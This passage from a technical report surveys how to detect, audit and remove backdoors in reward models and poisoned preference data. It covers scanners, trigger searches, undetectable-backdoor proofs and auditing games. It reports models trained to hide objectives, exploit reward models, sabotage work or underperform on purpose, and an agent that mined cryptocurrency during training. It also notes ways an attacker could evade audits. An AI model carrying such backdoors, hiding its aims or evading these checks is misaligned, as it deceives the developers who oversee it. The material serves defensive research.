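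### Lessons from TrojAI

Scanners often do well on models built by their own developers. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, started in 2020 and tested many teams' detectors on models the evaluators had withheld. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches.

Analysing the weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger was slower but arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Khilar cites a weights-only detector that also did worse on larger models. It separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its AUROC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is equivalent to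 guessing). The perfect score on models of less than half a billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of how well detection would work on a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

TrojAI also found that clean models have "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit much like planted triggers. This makes false alarms hard to avoid. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a test in which a scanner classified four of five tampered models as backdoored, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer who rejected suspicious models as well as backdoored ones would have rejected all 22.

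Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, suggest that this view is too pessimistic for fixed triggers in models of moderate size. The results largely do not address the report's main concern, which is triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

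### Scanning a reward model

The experiments above all used models that generate text, whereas a reward model returns only a score. TrojAI's teams found that adapting a detector to another kind of AI took substantial work. The last column of the table below is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the defender gets | Use on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
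| Competition winners | Several models with the same base, and a clean reward model | A candidate trigger | Comparing embeddings should work if related reward models are available |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | A verdict and candidate triggers | Only the attention test; the model writes no text to search |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The weights, the base model and ordinary prompts | An alarm when the trigger is used | Possible, as an alarm during training |
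| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean public model and about 10,000 harmless prompts | Prompts ranked by suspicion | Possible |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tuned models | One candidate token | Possible, but clean models from the same base may be hard to find |

Microsoft's scanner loses the most capability on reward models, because they can't recite their training examples and their single score includes no word probabilities from which to measure predictability. *From Poisoned to Aware*, which trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, also depends on generated text. A developer who has the weights could still use either method on a judge model that writes out its verdicts. If the judge is hosted, the developer can only send it test cases.

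The alarm in *Watch the Weights* may suit reward models better than chat models. A backdoored chat model is dangerous as soon as one user knows the trigger, whereas a backdoored reward model causes harm during the policy's training. The alarm would go off during that training, so the developer could set the flagged prompts aside before the policy learned from them.

A developer could also search for the trigger directly, but needs a different measure of success. The competition's participants looked for strings that led to harmful text. With a reward model, the sign of a backdoor is a string $t$ that reverses the ranking of a safe response $y^{\text{s}}$ and a harmful one $y^{\text{h}}$. Over $n$ test pairs, the average change in margin is

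$$D(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i(t) - m_i(\varnothing)\Big], \qquad m_i(t) = r(x_i + t,\, y_i^{\text{s}}) - r(x_i + t,\, y_i^{\text{h}})$$

where $m_i(\varnothing)$ is the margin without any added string. A string that lowers every score equally leaves $D$ at zero, as it should. A strongly negative $D$ is a reason to investigate.

Gradients can guide this search toward promising tokens because a reward model's score depends smoothly on its input embeddings. Participants in the competition lacked this advantage because they couldn't calculate gradients through the text that their models generated. The experience of Hughes and colleagues suggests that the search would often find an accidental weakness instead of the planted trigger, but both are worth knowing about for a developer who is about to train a policy on the scores.

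### Testing every token

A developer can search for one-token triggers by having the reward model score every token in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues uncovered the biases described earlier this way, scoring about 128,000 tokens for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2.

The same approach would work as a backdoor audit. To look for a trigger in responses, the developer adds each token to a set of ordinary answers and watches for a jump in score. To look for one in prompts, the developer calculates $D(t)$ for each token. With 100 test pairs and a vocabulary of 128,000, the second audit takes

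$$128{,}000 \times 100 \times 2 = 25.6 \text{ million scores}$$

or about seven hours at 1,000 scores a second.

A hundred pairs should be enough to detect an effect as large as the 31-point drop in accuracy that Rando and Tramèr measured with 212 poisoned pairs. Random error in a sample of 100 pairs is about 4.3 points. Across 128,000 harmless tokens, the largest drop expected by chance is about 19 points, so the trigger would stand out. Some harmless tokens will also cause real changes in the rankings, for example by changing the prompt's meaning, and a person would have to review those.

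The audit is complete only for single tokens. Testing every pair of tokens at that speed would take about a century. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which can find extreme cases but can't show that there are no others. If reward models react to fragments of a trigger as readily as the small Gemma model did, testing single tokens would also catch some longer triggers. But an attacker who expected the audit could train the model not to react to fragments, or use a trigger based on tone or topic.

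### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In one of their constructions, the backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the attacker's secret key. An auditor who can only query the model has no realistic chance of finding an input that activates it.

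Their stronger result covers auditors who can also read the weights, and it applies to certain simple networks with one layer of random features. It assumes that the attacker builds the model and secretly chooses numbers that should have been random. It also assumes that the auditor has limited computing power and that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA, are as hard as cryptographers believe. According to Khilar's review, later proofs extend undetectability to some image models and, for one class of deep networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power.

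None of these networks is a reward model built on a language model, so it is uncertain whether an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in one. But the results show that no scanner is guaranteed to work on every model. They also show that an auditor could not recover the trigger in these cases, because testing it would reveal the backdoor.

The assumption about who builds the model matters most for the supply chain. It fits the publisher of a reward model, who can set every weight, but not an annotator or dataset uploader, who can only supply examples from which the model has to learn the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits the attacker, who can't use data to plant a check that is too hard to learn, while a check that a model can learn can also be reconstructed from its weights. If that is right, backdoors from poisoned preference data are detectable in principle,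 but those in downloaded reward models may not be.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is possible for some tasks, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear function $f$ on a finite set of inputs. For any $r$,

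$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The defender picks $r$ at random, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input on its own looks completely random, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a trigger in $x$. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is right at least 98 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $r$ makes it more reliable.

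This works because the defender knows a rule that the correct answers follow, whatever the attacker did to the model. The paper's proofs cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and another class with a similarly regular structure. Nobody knows of such a rule for human preferences. A defender can't recover the right score for a medical answer by adding random text to it and subtracting that text's score, so the proofs don't provide a defence for reward models.

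The practical methods offer no guarantees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains a model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the model, those attacks succeeded more often than before, although the model then did little better than guessing on the knowledge test.

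Even a correctly identified trigger doesn't show a defender which weights to repair. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. After several years of testing, Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved because a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

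## What a developer can verify in practice

A developer who can't be certain that a model is clean can still check narrower claims, such as whether a reward model ranks answers sensibly on the developer's own prompts. The number of claims a developer can check depends mostly on what the supplier provides. The rough cost estimates below assume $3 an hour for an H100, a common NVIDIA processor for training, and $100 an hour for staff.

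| Access | What a developer can check | Typical cost | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores through an API | Accuracy on chosen inputs, and whether scores change over time | Under $100 of queries, plus days of labelling | Which model is answering, and how it treats inputs nobody sent |
| Weights only | The same on a fixed version, plus reactions to every single token | Up to about $300 of computing, plus a few days of work | What the model learned from, and most longer triggers |
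| Weights and data | Visible faults in the data, and whether the model fits it | Days or weeks of reading | Whether the publisher also trained on something else |
| Full training recipe | Whether the data and settings produce a similar model | From $10 to a few thousand dollars per training run | Poison that nobody recognises in the data, and flaws in the base model |

### Scores through an API

With a hosted judge, the developer can only send cases with known answers and count the mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

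$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can use the rule of three to say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a judge that fails whenever it appears has an overall failure rate of 0.0001 per cent, which is well within the limit. A sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly not include the trigger, so the tests do not show how the judge behaves when it is present, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would hardly help.

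An API customer also has to watch for changes in the judge's verdicts. One way is to keep a private set of, say, 1,000 comparisons and send it every week. Many judges give slightly different verdicts on the same input, so the developer should send the set twice on the first day and treat later changes as meaningful only if they exceed the difference between those two runs. The provider could still treat one customer or one topic differently without affecting the results on the private set.

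### Weights without data

Once the developer has the weights, the model can't change between the test and the training run. Testing is also cheap. *RewardBench 2* takes about eight minutes on an average 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter one. The run on the smaller model costs less than a dollar on one H100. Having the weights also makes scanners and single-token audits possible, with the limits described earlier.

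A developer can also easily compare a reward model's scores with those of an independently sourced one, but differences between reward models are normal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, five from each of five base models that differed only in their random seed for pretraining. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the largest reward models had a mean accuracy of 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16.

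Two downloaded reward models from different families will differ at least that much, so the amount of disagreement is a poor warning sign. The direction is more informative. Suppose a developer compares the two models on 200 pairs in which only one response praises a certain company, and they disagree on 50. If neither has an unusual bias, each should prefer the response with the praise in about half of those 50. If one prefers it in 45, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The developer still has to think of testing for that company, and the test doesn't show which of the two models has the bias.

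The comparison should use score differences between responses to the same prompt, because raw scores from two models aren't comparable.

### Weights and data

A developer who has the data can also run the filters described earlier and read samples, with an AI model doing some of the reading. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row SFT dataset and reports any problematic patterns and how common they are. In one example report, the pattern appeared in 80 to 90 per cent of rows. Poisoned rows are usually much rarer. If five of the 1,000 rows were bad, a sample of 200 would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one, and the auditor would still have to recognise it.

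The developer can also check whether the model plausibly trained on the published data. Models usually fit their training pairs slightly better than similar new ones, so if a reward model fits both equally well, the developer has reason to question the publisher's account. A good fit doesn't rule out extra data, because a publisher could add 212 poisoned pairs, leave them out of the release, and still have a model that fits the published pairs well.

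### Retraining from the full recipe

Retraining is the most direct test for undisclosed data. The developer trains a new reward model from the same base, using the published pairs and settings, then compares it with the downloaded model. The base has to match because, as Christian and colleagues found, reward models built on different bases can still differ in their values after identical preference training.

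Access to the data is usually a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per pair, training an 8-billion-parameter model for one pass over Skywork's corrected dataset of about 77,000 pairs takes under three H100-hours and costs about $8. A pass over 26 million pairs would take about 870 H100-hours and cost $2,600.

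Retraining a reward model on the same data will almost never reproduce its weights exactly, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the new output layer are random. Even with both fixed, different hardware can add numbers in a different order, which causes rounding differences that grow during training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward heads (output layers) trained on the same data, on top of the same frozen Gemma model, gave different scores to the same responses.

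A developer can measure this randomness by retraining several times. If $k$ retrained copies have a mean accuracy of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, another honest copy should fall within

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

about 95 per cent of the time. The factor $t$ allows for the small number of copies and is 2.78 for five. With a standard deviation of 0.6, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness models, the range is 1.8 points either side of the mean. A download outside that range deserves an explanation, though an undocumented setting is a likelier cause than an attack.

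A download inside the range could still have a backdoor. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 pairs, the 7B model's accuracy on ordinary prompts changed by only 1.4 points. A developer can make better use of the retrained copies by comparing score differences pair by pair and reading the pairs where the download falls furthest outside the copies' range. The copies can also serve as the clean references that some scanners need.

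These checks test whether the publisher described the training honestly. If the published data is poisoned, the retrained copies will learn from the poison too and will still closely match the published model.

### Training a trial policy

A developer can use a trial policy to see how the reward model behaves under optimisation. Best-of-N selection is the easiest version, since the developer only has to generate several answers per prompt and read the ones the reward model picks. Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the answers picked from 16 candidates.

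The situation is different for PPO. The researchers used 17 reward models to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary ones, from the same lineage as the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
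| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The average barely changed across a wide range of decent reward models, so it would be a poor test for a subtle fault. Policies trained with two of the flipped-preference reward models scored 54.2 and 56.4, about the same as policies trained with the high-scoring Llama-based reward models. A developer who saw a result this bad couldn't tell whether the labels were corrupt or the reward model was a poor match for the policy.

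Matching the judge's lineage to the student's may reduce security. Planted traits spread most easily through unrelated data when the two share a base model, so the pairing that worked best in these PPO runs is also the most exposed to that risk.

To isolate the effect of a third-party component, the developer needs to train policies with and without it and keep everything else the same. Each version needs several runs because scores vary with the random seed. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three runs that differed only in their seed scored 66.0, 65.2 and 62.7 per cent on 1,319 maths problems. With that much variation and three runs on each side, the two averages would have to differ by about 3.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

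A planted behaviour can show a much larger effect than that if the developer measures that specific behaviour. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, the share of insecure code on new prompts rose from 6 to 72 per cent during training, while an unpoisoned control stayed at 2 per cent. This is a good reason to test a few behaviours that an attacker might want, such as insecure code or praise for a company, as well as general ability.

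When the developer has no particular behaviour in mind, a calculation by Christian and colleagues can help to find one. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the policies trained without and with the component give to the same next token. The score for that token is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps tokens that neither policy would use from dominating the list. Christian and colleagues tested the score on a small Gemma model that they had fine-tuned to favour ten words related to authority. The score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried. It covers only one token at a time, so it suits short answers best. It can detect a trigger's effect only if the prompt contains the trigger.

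The trial also has to resemble the real run. It should use the same SFT data, because Sanderson and colleagues found PPO attacks that worked only when both the SFT data and the preferences were poisoned. It should also last as long as the real run, since one of Lai and colleagues' models showed no sign of its backdoor for 144 steps. If the policy can use tools, the developer should also log its outside connections. Lai and colleagues cite an agent from Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, which showed up in firewall alerts but not in the training monitors.

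### What audits have found

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known example. The model was trained to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including exploiting known errors in those reward models, and to hide this aim. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the aim. Those three had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model, so the game doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

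Repeated tests with AI auditors suggest that both help. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

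*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B and covering 14 hidden behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

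The results were much worse for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had preference-style training to stop them disclosing it. Across all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 22.2 per cent of those cases, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These models are probably closer to a policy trained on poisoned preferences than the easier models are, since the easier ones were trained on documents describing their own behaviour.

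One behaviour worked much like a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on example conversations. This is encouraging for scanners that rely on memorised triggers, because that model's training loss covered only the assistant's replies, so it wasn't trained to predict the user messages containing the trigger. But half of its 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the behaviour, a far higher share than a poisoner would normally control.

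Access to the model alone may not be enough for verification. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

### What laboratories say they check

Anthropic has described in some detail how it checks finished models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's standard audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

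The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent would detect a backdoor with a secret trigger.

Laboratories have published much less about how they check the preference data they buy or download. The published checks are mostly for quality, such as Anthropic's known-answer questions in 2022, Skywork's filtering and the removal of benchmark questions. NVIDIA names many of the datasets and models behind its rewards, which helps outsiders trace a fault but doesn't show whether NVIDIA looked for poisoned data. No laboratory appears to have published the share of deliberately poisoned pairs that its screening catches.

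Even a developer with full records can miss a flawed reward. Lai and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which OpenAI traced odd behaviour in a released model to one of its reward signals. Nobody had noticed the problem until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it.

### A worked case: a reward model with undisclosed data

A team of four wants to train a customer service assistant with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is attractive because it led the *RewardBench 2* table with 84.1 points. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the model was trained on 26 million curated pairs, which the team can't inspect. Nobody has reported tampering with this model. The team could run the following checks in order and stop if one fails.

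| Check | Staff time | Computing | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin the revision, record the hashes and load the weights without running the publisher's code | Half a day | None | Later changes to the files |
| 2. Label 500 pairs from the team's own product and compare the model's rankings | 2 days | Under $1 | Poor fit or a gross fault |
| 3. Score 40,000 responses with this and two unrelated reward models, then read the 200 sharpest disagreements | 2 days | Under $10 | A planted preference on a topic customers raise |
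| 4. Add every token in the vocabulary to 100 test pairs | 1 day | About $250 | Most one-token triggers |
| 5. Train three policies with this reward model and three with another | 3 days | About $900 | Effects that appear only under optimisation |

The total is about $8,000, nearly all of it wages. The fourth figure is based on texts of about 300 tokens, and the fifth is based on 50 H100-hours per run. A team that can afford only part of the list should keep the first three checks, which cost less than $4,000.

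A backdoored reward model can affect the policy only through the prompts and responses it scores during training. Unlike a user of a finished chatbot, the team can record all of them. Rescoring 100,000 training responses with a second reward model would take about half an hour on one H100. If a long trigger never appears in the record, it did not affect training. The training record is not enough if the team also uses the reward model to pick answers for live customers, because any customer could then type the trigger.

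Some risk remains after all five checks. The second reward model may share the first one's bias, or the planted preference may be too mild to stand out among ordinary disagreements. A trait could also spread through small score differences that no reader would notice.

The team should also ask whether it needs this model. The Allen Institute trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 350,000 pairs from two disclosed datasets, and it scored 72.8 on the same benchmark. Repeating that training would take about 12 H100-hours, or $35, per pass. The lower score may not matter much, since the PPO results varied little among decent reward models, although those results came from general benchmarks, not customer service. Disclosed data can still contain poison, but the team could inspect it and retrain without any part it distrusts.

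### Buying, building or avoiding preference labels

A developer that buys labels from a vendor can use the contract to ask for anonymous worker identifiers, the individual votes behind each label, and different people to write and rate prompts. The identifiers and votes let the developer look for a worker whose odd labels share a feature. They don't protect against someone at the vendor who can alter these records as well as the labels.

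Building a dataset in-house removes the vendor but may cost more than a small team expects. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per human label, 50,000 pairs would cost between $50,000 and $500,000, excluding management. AI labels for the same pairs would cost less than $500, but the model that produces them then becomes the third-party component. The developer's own staff can also make mistakes or act maliciously, and the base model usually still comes from elsewhere.

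Developers can avoid preference labels by using verifiable rewards for tasks whose answers can be tested reliably. They still have to check where the prompts came from and what the tests don't cover, such as security flaws in code that passes every unit test. Verifiable rewards don't help much with tone, tact or when to refuse a request.

For many teams, the most practical choice is to use verifiable rewards for maths and code and a small preference dataset for the rest. At two minutes per pair, a person can read all of a 5,000-pair dataset in about 170 hours, for roughly $17,000, but nobody could read all of a dataset with 26 million pairs.
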